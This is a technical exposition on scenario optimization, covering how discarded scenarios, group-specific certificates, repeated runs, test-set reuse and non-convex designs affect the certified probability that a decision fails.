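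With two variables, the cascade permits few additional discards. For N = 2,000, β = 10^−10 and a certified risk of about 8.6%, the discarding theorem permits 90 discards and the cascade 96. Suppose the data are exponentially distributed waiting times with a mean of one minute. The free optimizer drops almost only long waits, and its interval is about 3.1 minutes long. The cascade has to use half its discards on the shortest waits, which lie so close together that removing 48 of them barely shortens the interval. Its interval is about 3.7 minutes long, 19% longer than the free optimizer's, despite the six extra discards. For symmetric, bell-shaped data, trimming both ends equally is close to the best choice, so this restriction adds little to the interval's length.

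The cascade helps more when there are more variables, because the factor it avoids grows quickly with d. In the production problem with ten variables, it could discard 90 scenarios instead of 59. But Romao and colleagues caution that the 4% improvement there does not predict how the cascade will compare with greedy removal on other problems.

A user who doesn't know in advance which rule will do better can run both on the same data, each with its own permitted k, and keep the decision with the better objective value. The probability that the chosen certificate is false is then at most the sum of the two β values.

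## What the certificate says about the scenarios that are violated

All the bounds so far limit only V, the total probability that the decision fails in a fresh scenario. V can be the same whether the failures are spread over many kinds of situations or all belong to one kind. Stricter removal rules don't change this, because they only lower the limit on V.

### How often one kind of situation can fail

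Suppose that a certain kind of situation, such as a night of severe frost, has probability p. Let V_A be the probability that the decision fails in such a situation, and V_B the probability that it fails in any other. Then

V = p·V_A + (1 − p)·V_B.

If V ≤ ε, the first term alone cannot exceed ε, and hence

V_A ≤ min(1, ε/p).

The bound can be reached, since all the failures may fall on frosty nights. Campi and Garatti compute a certified risk of 0.097 for 90 discarded scenarios. At that risk, the solution may fail in up to 19% of cases of a kind that makes up half of all situations, and in up to nearly half the cases of a kind that makes up a fifth. It may fail in every case of a kind whose probability is below 9.7%.

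This can happen in the example of the firm that supplies several warehouses. Suppose it has five, and each scenario is one order at one of them, with a size uniform between 0 and 100 units. An order fails if it exceeds the stock at that warehouse. Four busy warehouses each receive 24% of the orders and a remote one receives 4%, so 2,000 sampled orders include about 480 for each busy warehouse and about 80 for the remote one. Covering every sampled order takes about 498 units of stock in total. With five variables, 90 discards and β = 10^−10, the certified risk is 0.097, as for the strip.

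Discarding the largest remaining order lowers the necessary stock by an average of 0.2 units at a busy warehouse and 1.2 units at the remote one, where 80 orders are spread over the same range and so lie about six times as far apart. The optimizer therefore discards all 80 remote orders, keeps no stock there and uses its last ten discards elsewhere. The certificate remains true even though every future remote order fails.

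The firm could have used the 90 discards in other ways. The averages below assume exactly 80 remote orders and an even spread of the other discards over the busy warehouses:

| Where the 90 discards fall | Total stock | Remote orders that fail | Other orders that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 remote, 10 elsewhere | 397 | 100% | 0.7% |
| 18 at each warehouse | 461 | 23% | 4.0% |
| Same share everywhere | 475 | 6% | 4.7% |
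| None remote, 90 elsewhere | 479 | 1.2% | 4.9% |

In all four cases about 4.7% of all orders fail, and the discarding theorem gives the same certificate. (In about one sample in eight, more than 90 remote orders turn up, and the optimizer can then discard only most of them.)

### Why cheap solutions give up whole groups

The remote orders in this example are no larger than the others, only rarer. Covering them takes as much stock as at any other warehouse but prevents far fewer failures. The certificate measures how often failures occur, and an optimizer that minimizes cost gives up protection where it costs most per scenario.

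Similarity between scenarios strengthens the effect. Scenarios that are expensive to satisfy often need the same provision, such as a larger heater or a second generator, and the user saves its cost only by discarding all of them. Suppose the 80 remote orders all lie between 90 and 100 units. Discarding 79 of them saves less than 10 units of stock, and discarding the last saves another 90 or so. A greedy rule compares single deletions. It gains only about 0.12 units from the average remote discard and 0.21 from one elsewhere, so it will usually leave most of the remote orders in place. An exact search finds that discarding the whole group saves much more stock. A better solver can therefore shift failures from everyone to one group while N, k, ε and β stay the same.

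Failures confined to one kind of situation also occur outside scenario programs. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) describes a US recall query about self-driving cars that could slow or stop for school buses with flashing red lights or extended stop arms, then pass them. Most of the incidents happened after the date Waymo gave for finishing a software remedy. Stopped school buses are presumably a tiny share of what a car encounters, so a limit on the overall failure rate would do little to limit how often cars fail near them.

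### Lowering the overall limit

The simplest remedy is to choose a smaller ε. If the firm discards nothing, its certified risk is 0.017, and any group with a probability of at least 4% fails in at most about 42% of its cases. With ten discards, that limit rises to 78%. With twenty, the certified risk is 0.041, so there is no limit for a group with a probability of 4%.

This protection covers every sufficiently common group at once, including groups that nobody has thought of. But the user must give up nearly all discards everywhere to protect a few situations. The more targeted remedies require someone to name the groups before looking at the discards.

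### A separate certificate for each group

Schildbach, Fagiano and Morari (2012), in *Randomized Solutions to Convex Programs with Multiple Chance Constraints*, give each constraint i its own risk level ε_i, its own N_i scenarios and its own allowance of k_i discards. The guarantee has the form of the discarding theorem:

P{V_i > ε_i} ≤ C(k_i+ρ_i−1, k_i) · Σ_{j=0}^{k_i+ρ_i−1} C(N_i, j) ε_i^j (1 − ε_i)^(N_i−j).

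Here the support rank ρ_i, the number of dimensions of the decision that constraint i can restrict, replaces the number of variables. To prove the result for the case with no discarded scenarios, Schildbach and colleagues hold the scenarios of all other constraints fixed and treat them as part of the problem. Only constraint i's N_i scenarios are then random, so the 2008 theorem applies to them. The same argument works for groups of situations if each group's scenarios are drawn independently from that group's own distribution.

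The price is that each group has to rely on its own data. For 80 scenarios, five variables, no discards and β = 10^−10, the condition is

Σ_{j=0}^{4} C(80, j) ε^j (1 − ε)^(80−j) ≤ 10^−10,

which gives ε ≈ 0.354. The user can state with near-certainty only that about 35% of such situations will fail at most. To certify this group at 0.097 as well, the user would need 337 scenarios of its kind, or about 8,400 in all if they make up 4% of the sample. Collecting extra scenarios from the rare group is cheaper where this is possible. Accepting β = 0.05 for the group would lower its certified level to 0.11.

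A small support rank also lowers the certified level. Remote orders restrict only the stock at the remote warehouse, so ρ = 1, and the certified level for 80 orders is 0.25. Allowing four remote discards raises it back to 0.354, because the formula then contains the same five terms.

Schildbach and colleagues demonstrate the savings on the problem of finding the smallest box around random points, with a separate 1% limit on the probability of violation in each dimension. In ten dimensions, they need 1,903 scenarios per dimension, whereas the standard approach needs 5,020 in total. In 500 dimensions, the figures are 2,311 and 115,786. However, the standard approach gives a stronger guarantee, because it limits the probability that a point falls outside the box in any dimension to 1%, while ten separate 1% limits allow up to 10%.

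Discards create a further difficulty if one optimizer chooses them for all groups together. The discards from the other groups then depend on a given group's sample, and the optimizer may favour designs that happen to suit that sample. The argument that holds the other scenarios fixed does not directly cover this case, although the version of the theorem with discards allows each removal rule to depend on the whole sample. A cautious user can choose each group's discards from that group's data alone.

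Schildbach and colleagues also give an alternative condition that avoids the difficulty. They call a constraint monotonic if every new scenario that rules out a previously acceptable decision also rules out the optimal acceptable one. The warehouses meet this condition because an order that exceeds a previously sufficient stock level also exceeds the smallest such level.

In his September 2026 paper on exact risk laws, Calafiore works out a similar case where a planner sizes a reserve for each of several service regions. With continuous demand and no discards, each region behaves like the running example, and the shortage probabilities are independent. This requires each region to have its own reserve. If the planner could shift a shared reserve between regions, the largest demand in each region would generally no longer determine the decision.

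### Adding up the certificates

Calafiore's paper on conformal prediction gives a rule for combining several group certificates into one for the whole system. Suppose that, for each block j, V_j ≤ ε_j holds with probability at least 1 − β_j. Then, with probability at least 1 minus the sum of the β_j, the probability that at least one block fails is at most the sum of the ε_j. The blocks need not be independent.

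For groups that exclude one another, V_j is the probability that a situation belongs to group j and fails, so each group's certified level counts in proportion to the group's probability. Suppose that the 80 rare scenarios have a certified level of 0.354, and that the other 1,920, with 90 discards, have one of about 0.102. The overall limit is then

0.04 · 0.354 + 0.96 · 0.102 ≈ 0.112.

A limit for the rare group thus raises the certified overall risk from just under 0.098 to 0.112.

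How the user divides the total risk also matters. Calafiore simulates a controller that predicts a system's output four steps ahead, with a safety margin for each step. Three ways of dividing a total risk of 0.22 among the steps give almost the same average probability, about 6%, that the output leaves the predicted range at some step. But when the controller uses the margins to push the output as high as it can below a fixed limit, the average probability that the output exceeds the limit is 1.7% if most of the permitted risk falls on the later steps and 0.25% if most falls on the earlier ones. To get the lower probability, the controller has to choose a much weaker input, 0.24 instead of 0.35.

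Adding up the separate limits gives a loose bound when there are many blocks, because the sum allows for all the risks being at their upper limits together. *Scenario theory for multi-criteria data-driven decision making* (Garatti, Manieri and colleagues, 2026) bounds the risks jointly instead. For ten criteria with 1,500 scenarios each, four support constraints per criterion and β = 10^−7, the sum is 0.216 and the joint bound is 0.054. With 60 criteria and one support constraint each, the sum exceeds one and is uninformative, while the joint bound is 0.073.

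The theorem assumes that a decision stays the same when new scenarios that it already satisfies are added. An optimizer that chooses which scenarios to discard based on cost can break this assumption, as it does for the shortest interval. A user who enforces all the scenarios therefore gets the gain, but one who discards some may not.

### Forbidding discards in named groups

A user can also exclude a group from discarding. In the warehouse example, excluding remote orders lowers their average failure rate from 100% to 1.2%, but the 90 discards then save only about 19 units of stock instead of 101. The certified level for remote orders is still 0.25, because 80 orders are too few to prove the much lower rate that the firm can expect.

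The rule protects only the groups on the list. If the firm protects the remote warehouse as a whole, the optimizer may instead violate scenarios with orders for some bulky product at the busy warehouses. After solving, the user can sort the discarded scenarios by kind and compare the counts with those in the whole sample. This comparison is a useful warning, but a group defined after seeing the discards depends on the data, so the user can't treat its 80 scenarios as an independent sample for a certificate.

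### Charging for the size of each violation

A different approach drops the fixed number of discards. Campi and Garatti (2020), in *Scenario optimization with relaxation*, let the optimizer violate any scenario but charge it for the amount. If scenario δᵢ requires f(x, δᵢ) ≤ 0, the problem becomes

minimize c(x) + ρ·(ξ₁ + … + ξ_N) subject to f(x, δᵢ) ≤ ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0,

where c(x) is the cost, ξᵢ is the size of the violation in scenario i and ρ is now the price per unit. The toolbox by Wooding and colleagues includes this form. Giving up a whole group is no longer free once the discards are available, because every large shortfall adds to the bill.

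At each warehouse, one more unit of stock costs 1 and saves ρ for each order that still exceeds the stock, so the firm adds stock until at most 1/ρ orders remain unmet. With ρ = 1/18.5, it leaves 18 orders unmet at each of the five warehouses, as in the second row of the table. The remote warehouse gets 76 units of stock instead of none, but 23% of its orders still fail, against 4% elsewhere, because the penalty equalizes the number of unmet orders rather than their share. A warehouse with 18 orders or fewer in the sample would still receive no stock. To equalize the shares, the firm would have to set a higher penalty per unit of shortfall for rare groups.

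The certificate for this method uses the complexity s, the number of scenarios that the solution violates or meets exactly. Campi and Garatti compute lower and upper limits on V from N, s and β, for any distribution under which every decision has zero probability of meeting the constraint exactly. In the example, s is 90 + 5 = 95, and for β = 10^−10 their equations give limits of about 0.021 and 0.090. The upper limit is lower than the 0.097 from the discarding theorem, but it still applies only to the total. Because 0.090 exceeds 0.04, every remote order could fail and V could still be within the limit.

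Penalties also account for the severity of failures, which V doesn't measure. An order that exceeds the stock by one unit counts as much in V as one that exceeds it by 90. A penalty on the squared violation discourages large shortfalls more strongly than a linear one. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) uses such a penalty when fine-tuning language models, to control both how often the constraints fail and by how much. Another option is to limit the expected shortfall, the average loss over a fixed share of the worst outcomes, as *A Scenario-Based Approach for Stochastic Economic Model Predictive Control* (2025) does for a controller operating under uncertain electricity prices.

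### When one overall limit is enough

A single ε is the right measure if all failures are equally bad and the same party bears them. If the firm supplies its own repair crews, and every missing part costs it the same wherever the crew is, the cheapest row of the table is the best one. The same number of orders fail as with equal shares, and the firm needs 78 fewer units of stock. A separate limit for the remote warehouse would cost money without preventing any failures overall.

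Garatti and colleagues also distinguish between separate risks, which are useful when the criteria have different priorities, and the joint risk, which matters when violating any one criterion would be disruptive. A bridge designer, for example, will mainly care about the joint risk, because failure under wind is as bad as failure under load.

The argument does not apply to a firm whose orders come from different customers, because the customers near the remote warehouse lose all of their deliveries while the saving in stock goes to the firm or to customers elsewhere. It also does not hold if failures do more harm when they are concentrated in one place. A town that misses one delivery in twenty can usually wait for the next, but a town with no stock will not get one.

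## Repeated runs, tuned discards and reused scenarios

The discarding theorem covers one problem with one N and one k, all fixed before anyone sees the data. In practice, designers compare several values of k, repeat the procedure on new samples, and revise the problem after a disappointing result. Each of these gives them another chance to choose a decision that looks good only because its sample was misleading.

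### Choosing k after seeing the costs

A user who computes the largest permitted k from N, d, ε and β does so without looking at the scenarios, so the theorem applies as it stands. A user who solves the problem for several values of k and keeps the best compromise needs a guarantee that covers all of them together. Campi and Garatti obtain one by applying the theorem to each value k₁, …, k_M with its own ε_i and β_i:

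P^N{V(x_{N,k_i}) ≤ ε_i for all i = 1, …, M} ≥ 1 − (β₁ + … + β_M).

If all M certificates are true, then so is the one the user picks, whatever the reason for picking it.

The sum is only an upper limit, because the certificates tend to be false on the same samples. Suppose the planner in the running example has fifteen demands and considers dropping none or one. At β = 0.05 the certified risks are 0.181 and 0.279, respectively. The probability that at least one certificate is false is 0.078, compared with the 0.10 given by the sum. However the planner chooses between them, the chosen certificate is therefore false with probability at most 0.078.

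When β = 10^−10, adding up β over the comparisons barely weakens the guarantee. The sum was 10^−9 for the ten strips and would be only 10^−4 for a million comparisons. When β = 0.05, the sum reaches one after twenty comparisons, so there is no longer any guarantee.

A user can also keep the total β fixed and divide it among the comparisons. This raises the certified risk only slightly because β enters the bound through its logarithm. For the strip with 90 discards, dividing 10^−10 equally among ten values of k raises the certified risk from 0.0977 to 0.0997. Dividing it among all 91 values from 0 to 90 raises the certified risk to 0.1015 and lets the user stop removing points whenever the width looks good enough.

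The same sum applies when a user collects data in stages and stops once the result is satisfactory, provided the possible sample sizes were fixed in advance. The stages may share scenarios because adding failure probabilities does not require independence.

### The cheapest of many runs

Trying twenty removal heuristics on one sample, with k scenarios removed each time, does not change β, the theorem's bound on the probability of drawing a bad sample. But drawing twenty samples makes it more likely that at least one is bad, because each draw is another chance to get one.

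In the running example with N = 15 and ε = 0.2, one run produces a false certificate with probability 0.035. Suppose the planner repeats the run with fresh demands and keeps the lowest stock. The lowest stock has the largest violation probability, so its certificate is false whenever any of the certificates is false. For R runs, this has probability 1 − (1 − 0.035)^R:

| Runs | Probability that the cheapest run's certificate is false | Average V of the cheapest run | Scenarios per run needed to restore 0.035 |
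|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.035 | 0.06 | 15 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 23 |
| 20 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 29 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.29 | 36 |

With twenty runs, the cheapest stock exceeds the permitted risk on average, even though each run followed the procedure correctly. The same problem arises when several teams work independently and a manager buys the cheapest of their designs. None of the teams can detect it from their own data.

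The last column applies the union bound. With R runs, the probability that at least one certificate is false is at most Rβ, so each run must use β/R to keep that probability at or below β. Twenty runs then need 29 scenarios each instead of 15. If the planner has only 15 per run, the certified risk for the run with the lowest objective value is 0.345 instead of 0.2. In problems with more variables, that run need not be the riskiest, but Rβ is still a valid bound.

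Repeating the run also uses data inefficiently. Twenty runs with 29 demands each use 580 demands, and the smallest of the twenty stocks averages 0.88. A planner who pools 552 demands and discards the 93 largest gets an average stock of 0.83 with about the same probability of a false certificate.

Repetition does no harm if the user uses every design instead of selecting among them. Berger and Jungers (2025), in *Online Complexity Estimation for Repetitive Scenario Design*, study tasks in which a system repeatedly solves similar problems, such as planning a path around moving obstacles. Here β is the long-run frequency of designs that exceed the risk limit, so a planner who sets a new stock level every day with β = 0.035 exceeds the limit on about 13 days a year. Berger and Jungers use the measured risk of earlier solutions to learn how risk depends on N, and then adjust the next sample size.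 For problems whose complexity is fixed, they prove that the sample size converges to the smallest one that meets the limit with the required probability. However, the method has to measure the risk of each solution, and their analysis doesn't count the extra scenarios this may require.

### Redesigning on the same scenarios

Changing the problem after seeing the data is harder to account for, because the final problem may show no trace of the change. Suppose the planner wants to lower the stock on some days and keep a full stock of 1 on the rest. The records list twenty yes-or-no features of each day, such as whether it rained. Each feature is present on half of the days, and the features are independent of demand and of one another.

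If the planner picks a feature in advance and stocks the highest demand seen on days with that feature, the certificate V ≤ 0.2 is false with probability 0.035, as before. It is false when none of the fifteen days has both the feature and a demand above 0.6, and each day has both with probability 0.2. If the planner instead picks the feature whose days had the lowest peak demand, the probability of a false certificate rises to 0.36. This is lower than the 0.51 for twenty fresh samples only because the twenty features share the same fifteen demands.

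In both cases the final problem has N = 15, d = 1 and k = 0, and none of these numbers reflects the nineteen rejected features.

Changing the constraints can create a similar gap. If the three scenarios that raise the objective value most all involve heavy snow, the designer may declare snow to be outside the specification. The new certificate then has k = 0 and a lower objective value, but V no longer includes failures in snow. Keeping the original requirement and counting the three scenarios as discards would be more honest, and the theorem covers this if k = 3 was among the values considered from the start.

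Statisticians study this problem as adaptive data analysis. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulation by Freedman in which the analyst keeps only the variables that appear related to an outcome, then fits a regression to them on the same data. The regression shows significant relationships even though none exist.

They also show how to bound the damage. Suppose a first look at the data can have |Y| different results, and the analyst responds to each result with a particular next analysis. If each of these analyses, fixed in advance, goes wrong with probability at most β, then the one that the analyst actually carries out goes wrong with probability at most

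|Y| · β.

The proof is again a union bound, this time over everything the analyst might have seen. For scenario programs, a designer who makes twenty yes-or-no choices based on the data multiplies β by about a million. If β = 10^−10, the result is about 10^−4, which many users would accept. A designer who studies a plot of all 2,000 points cannot use this argument, because there are too many possible plots for the bound to be useful.

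Another option is to show the designer only a differentially private summary of the scenarios. Such a summary contains random noise, so changing any single scenario has little effect on the probability of any particular output. For 2,000 scenarios and β = 10^−10, a theorem that Dwork and colleagues quote allows an effect of up to about 8%. If the designer bases the redesign only on this summary, the probability of a false certificate is at most 3√β, or 3 × 10^−5. However, the noise may hide the scenarios the designer wanted to know about.

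Later work measures how much information an analysis reveals about the data. According to *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), Russo and Zou use mutual information, an average measure, to study feature selection. Dwork and colleagues point out that limiting this average doesn't ensure that very small failure probabilities stay small. By their formula, one bit of mutual information can raise a failure probability of 10^−10 to about 0.015. They propose a stricter measure, max-information, one bit of which can at most double the failure probability.

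### Testing on fresh scenarios

The simplest remedy is to test the finished design on scenarios that nobody used to create it. If r of m fresh scenarios violate the design, the certified risk η is the solution of

Σ_{i=0}^{r} C(m,i) η^i (1 − η)^(m−i) = β.

This is the Clopper–Pearson bound, and it has the same form as the discarding bound with d = 1 and k = r. The number of variables does not appear, because the design was fixed before the test. A strip that misses 90 of 2,000 fresh points has a certified risk of 0.081 at β = 10^−10, compared with 0.098 when the 90 misses are discards from the data that shaped it. (A fitted strip will usually miss more fresh points than it discarded, though.)

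*A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds of Convex Scenario Programs with Validation Tests* (Shang and You, 2019) includes an example with 10 violations in 100 tests and β = 10^−6. The risk bound η is 0.30, whereas a simpler exponential bound gives 0.36. Such a test needs many scenarios to certify a low risk, so Shang and You combine its result with the number of support constraints found during the design. Suppose a designer used 50 scenarios, found one support constraint and then saw no violations in 30 tests. For β = 10^−6, the combined formula certifies a risk of 0.21, compared with 0.33 from the support constraint alone and 0.37 from the test alone.

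The combined bound never exceeds the bound from the support constraints, even if the design fails all 30 tests. Shang and You justify this by noting that 30 failures are extremely improbable when the design bound holds. A user who sees 30 failures should therefore doubt that the two sets of scenarios come from the same distribution, and should not rely on the 0.33.

Their guarantee covers one design followed by one test. They warn that the user must not repeat the validation, with the same design or another, until the result is satisfactory. Methods that repeat it have to include the repetitions in the calculation.

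Calafiore (2016), in *On Repetitive Scenario Design*, draws fresh design scenarios and fresh test scenarios in every round and stops at the first design that passes. Since the rounds are independent,

P(the returned design is bad) = P(a round's design is bad and passes) / P(a round's design passes).

Repetition multiplies the probability of wrongly passing a bad design in one round by the expected number of rounds. In Calafiore's example, a controller has eleven variables, ε = 0.005 and β = 10^−12. A single run without a test needs 10,440 scenarios. With only 2,000, the design has a probability of up to about 0.58 of exceeding the risk limit, but a test on 63,000 fresh scenarios brings the overall probability of returning a bad design below 10^−12. The expected number of rounds is at most 9.64, and the average in 100 trials was 1.27. The procedure took 224 seconds on average instead of 2,790,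 because checking a scenario is much faster than optimizing over it.

Chamanbaz and colleagues instead set a maximum number of rounds and divide the permitted failure probability among them. Suppose ε = 0.01 and the total failure probability is 10^−10, with half reserved for the last design. By their formula, a single test then needs about 2,360 scenarios without a violation. With up to nineteen tests, each needs about 2,630 to 2,660. Their method and Cannon's two-stage procedure also require new design and test scenarios in every round.

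Someone with only 500 patient records cannot draw new scenarios for every round, and will be tempted to use the same test set again.

### When a test set stops being a test set

A test set can be reused after a failed test if the designer learns only that the design failed. Suppose the designer tries up to twenty designs on the same test scenarios and stops at the first pass. The designer tries a new design only if all earlier ones failed, so the test results determine only when the designer stops. The twenty designs can therefore be treated as fixed in advance. If each test has probability at most β of passing a bad design, the probability of wrongly passing any bad design is at most 20β.

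More detailed feedback weakens the guarantee much more. A test on 1,000 scenarios that returns the number of violations has 1,001 possible results. By the |Y| · β rule, if that number guides the redesign, β = 10^−10 becomes 10^−7 for the next test on the same scenarios. It becomes 10^−4 after two such redesigns and 0.1 after three. If the designer instead learns which ten of the 1,000 scenarios failed, there are about 2.6 × 10^23 possible results, and the bound exceeds one after a single redesign. From then on, these scenarios are design data, and passing the test is no stronger evidence about the design than its success on the scenarios used to fit it.

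Dwork and colleagues use this counting argument in SparseValidate, a method for sharing one holdout set among many analyses. The method answers yes-or-no questions about the holdout set and stops after a fixed number of failed validations. With a limit of three failures, there are fewer than 170,000 possible histories before the hundredth question, so β increases from 10^−10 to less than 2 × 10^−5. An analyst whose designs usually pass can therefore reuse the holdout set many times.

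Their other method, Thresholdout, returns averages, such as a design's failure rate. If the training set and the holdout set roughly agree, it returns the training value, which the analyst already knows. If they differ by more than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the holdout value with added noise, which it can do only a fixed number of times. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the analyst overfits only a limited number of times.

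### What a certificate should report

The numbers N, k, d, ε and β describe only the last calculation. To know whether β is the right failure probability, a reader also needs the number of runs, including abandoned ones, and the rule that selected the reported result. The correction depends on whether that result came from the only run, the best of twenty, or the first of twenty to pass a fresh test.

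For the discards, the certificate should give the list of k values considered, the β assigned to each, and whether the user drew up the list before seeing any objective values. For the strip, the entry could read "k chosen from 0, 10, …, 90 after inspecting the widths; total β = 10^−9."

The history of the data takes more effort to record. It should include every earlier use of the same scenarios, the design families and features the designer tried on them, and the feedback from each test. A team that reuses a test set should log whether it saw a pass, the number of failures or the failed scenarios, since the effect ranges from a correction by a factor of twenty to a complete loss of the guarantee.

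If nobody kept such a history, the only option left is to test the final solution once on new scenarios, with the acceptable risk and β set beforehand. A strip that misses 47 of 1,000 new points has a certified risk of about 0.103 at β = 10^−10, however many runs, features and discarded ideas came before the test.

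## Non-convex and learned designs

In a convex problem, the number of variables d limits how many scenarios the decision can depend on, and the bounds for discarded scenarios use this limit. Without convexity, even a one-variable decision can depend on any number of scenarios, and the number of weights in a neural network gives no usable limit either. The user can instead solve the problem first and then count the scenarios the decision depends on.

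### One variable, seven scenarios

Suppose a clinic wants to hold a daily meeting in the earliest time slot that had no emergency on any of the sampled days, and each day has exactly one emergency. The slot number is the only decision variable, so d = 1. If the answer is slot 8, each of the seven earlier slots had an emergency on at least one sampled day, so reproducing the answer takes at least seven of those days. The proof that caps the number of support constraints at d does not apply because each day permits every slot except one, and a set with a hole in it is not convex.

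Some non-convex problems do have a limit on the number of scenarios needed to determine the solution. *A general scenario theory for non-convex optimization and decision making* (Campi, Garatti and Ramponi, 2018) cites a limit of (d₁ + 1)·2^d₂ − 1 for problems that have d₁ continuous and d₂ whole-number variables and are otherwise convex. This limit roughly doubles with each additional whole-number variable. *Computing Essential Sets for Convex and Non-convex Scenario Problems* (Geng, Xie and Modarresi, 2019) notes that such loose limits would make power scheduling require 1,000 to 10,000 times more scenarios than necessary.

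A flexible design can also copy the sample. The rule "list every sampled situation" produces a list that is certain to fail on a fresh draw from a continuous distribution, but the same rule can work well with other distributions. When Campi and colleagues listed every symbol observed in 1,000 simulated draws, they found only 11 different ones, so 11 scenarios are enough to reproduce the list. The rule alone is therefore not enough to predict how well its result will generalize. The same is true of a large neural network, which may learn a pattern or memorize the examples.

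### Complexity and the bound of 2018

A support list is a compression set that includes every violated scenario and is irreducible, meaning that dropping any further scenario would change the decision. The complexity s is the size of the smallest support list.

Under this definition, discarded scenarios count toward the complexity automatically. A strip that leaves out 90 points has a complexity of at least 90, however they were chosen. Any other scenarios that influenced the choice, as the point 0.10 did for the shortest interval, must also be on the list.

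Campi and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − β, the violation probability is at most

ε(s) = 1 − (β / (N · C(N,s)))^(1/(N−s)),

with ε(N) = 1. The proof uses the same union bound over groups as the convex theory did before 2008, but for every possible size of list. The probability that any group of s scenarios leads to a false certificate is at most C(N,s)·(1 − ε(s))^(N−s), which the formula sets equal to β/N. Adding up the N possible sizes from 0 to N − 1 gives β.

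For N = 1,000, s = 20 and β = 10^−6, the expression in the outer brackets is about 3 × 10^−51. Its 980th root is 0.888, so the certified risk is 0.112. For a convex problem with d = 20, the 2008 theorem gives 0.048.

The proof works for any fixed rule that turns a sample into one decision, including a solver that stops at a local optimum. Campi and colleagues assume that the decision satisfies every scenario, but their proof uses this assumption only for scenarios outside the list. The proof therefore still holds when scenarios are discarded, provided the list includes the discarded ones.

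### Tighter bounds for true optima

Campi and Garatti first developed this way of judging a solution after the fact for convex problems. They showed that a user who finds k support constraints in a problem with more than k variables can draw nearly the same conclusions as if the problem had only k variables. Garatti and Campi, in *Risk and Complexity in Scenario Optimization*, went on to study the joint distribution of the two quantities. They found it so concentrated that the observed complexity gives a close estimate of the risk, whatever the distribution of the scenarios. In *Non-convex scenario optimization*, Garatti and Campi (2023) extended the theory beyond convex problems. The certified risk is now 1 − t, where t solves

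C(N,s) · t^(N−s) = (β/N) · Σ_{i=s}^{N−1} C(i,s) t^(i−s).

Replacing the sum on the right with 1 gives the 2018 formula. For N = 1,000 and s = 20, the sum is about 3 × 10^26, which lowers the certified risk from 11.2% to 5.5%. The extra terms come from smaller samples. A list that determines the optimum of the whole sample also determines the optimum of any smaller sample that contains the list, which limits the probability of a bad optimum.

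For N = 1,000 and β = 10^−6, the three bounds compare as follows:

| Number of scenarios that determine the decision | Convex problem, number known in advance | Later bound, number observed | 2018 bound, number observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.5% | 3.9% |
| 20 | 4.8% | 5.5% | 11.2% |
| 100 | 15% | 16% | 32% |

With the later bound, not knowing the complexity in advance raises the certified risk only slightly. The difference between the 2018 and later bounds is similar for the strip around 2,000 points. If the 90 discarded points and five others were enough to reproduce the strip, the certified risk at β = 10^−10 would be 19% by the 2018 formula and 8.9% by the later one, compared with 9.8% from the discarding theorem.

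The later bound requires that an optimal solution exists and is unique after tie-breaking, and that the procedure finds it. Adding a scenario that a global optimum already satisfies leaves it optimal, but may send a local solver to a different local optimum. Campi and colleagues show that this matters with a geometric version of the largest-gap rule on a circle. Two scenarios always determine that decision, yet its risk is higher than the convex formula with d = 2 allows. A user with a local solver therefore has to use the 2018 bound.

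If the support list is also unique with probability one, a property called non-degeneracy, the theory gives a lower limit on the risk as well. The clinic's problem lacks this property because several days may rule out the same slot, and any one of them could go on the list. *Scenario optimization with constraint relaxation in a non-convex setup* (Garatti and Campi, 2023) extends the approach to non-convex problems in which the optimizer may violate scenarios in exchange for a penalty.

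### Finding a support list

The basic method removes scenarios one at a time and solves the problem again after each removal. It discards the scenario permanently if the decision stays the same and puts it back otherwise. After one pass through the sample, the remaining scenarios form a support list for any scenario program solved to optimality, though perhaps not the smallest. Finding the smallest is much harder. According to Geng and colleagues, the only known method that always works is to try all 2^N subsets.

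Campi and colleagues applied the one-by-one method to a controller that must bring an uncertain system close to a target in eight steps, using only whole-number inputs from −5 to 5. The limit for whole-number variables allows up to 511 scenarios to determine the solution, which is too many for a useful certificate from a sample of 1,000. The support list contained three scenarios, and the certified risk was 3.9%. In 100 repetitions with new samples, the list contained three to seven scenarios, the certified risk never exceeded 5.9%, and every certificate was true.

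For convex problems, the Scen-Opt toolbox of Wooding and colleagues (October 2026) first selects the scenarios with nonzero multipliers, which are the ones that the solution violates or meets exactly. It then solves the problem with this selection alone. If the optimal value is unchanged, it prunes only the selection, one scenario at a time; otherwise, it prunes the full sample. In one benchmark, a robot navigation problem with 118 variables and 500 scenarios, a single scenario determined the solution. The toolbox certifies a risk of 4.0% at β = 10^−6, whereas the 2008 theorem with d = 118 gives about 33%.

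The shortcut does not carry over to non-convex problems. When the clinic chooses slot 8, an emergency in slot 3 is far from that solution, but removing that emergency would change the choice to slot 3. Wooding and colleagues leave non-convex problems to future versions.

### Why the count may be too high but not too low

The theorem holds for any valid list, but a longer list gives a weaker certificate because ε(s) rises with s. A user who runs out of computing time can therefore stop pruning early and still have a valid certificate. In the extreme case, the list is the whole sample, which is valid but provides no guarantee.

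A list that is too short does not reproduce the decision, so the theorem does not apply. This can happen if each scenario is removed on its own and always put back before the next is tested. If every early slot at the clinic had emergencies on two or more days, no single removal changes the answer, and the count is zero. For N = 1,000 and β = 10^−6, the 2018 formula would then give 2.1%, while the correct list of seven days gives 5.9%. A programming error can also make the count too low. Wooding and colleagues warn that if a future version solves several problems in parallel and lets them share variables, one run may overwrite another's values and make the complexity look lower than it is.

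The safest check is to run the complete procedure on the list alone and compare the result with the original decision. If they match, the list is long enough, even if it is not minimal.

### A cheap count for power schedules

Pruning can be very slow if each solve is itself a hard problem. Gallo, Zoggia and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints*, avoid it for problems in which each scenario only shifts the limits that the decision has to respect. Their constraints have the form

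g(x) ≤ b(δᵢ),

with q separate requirements. The decision x may include yes-or-no choices and g may be any function, but δ appears only on the right.

A test of the method uses real demand data from Spain to set power schedules for the next day. The problem has 480 variables, 384 of them binary, but the scenarios affect only 24 constraints, one for each hour's demand. A schedule that covers the highest sampled demand in every hour covers the whole sample. It can fail on a new day only if demand in some hour exceeds the sampled peak for that hour. Its risk is therefore no higher than that of the solution to a simple convex problem whose 24 variables are the hourly peaks.

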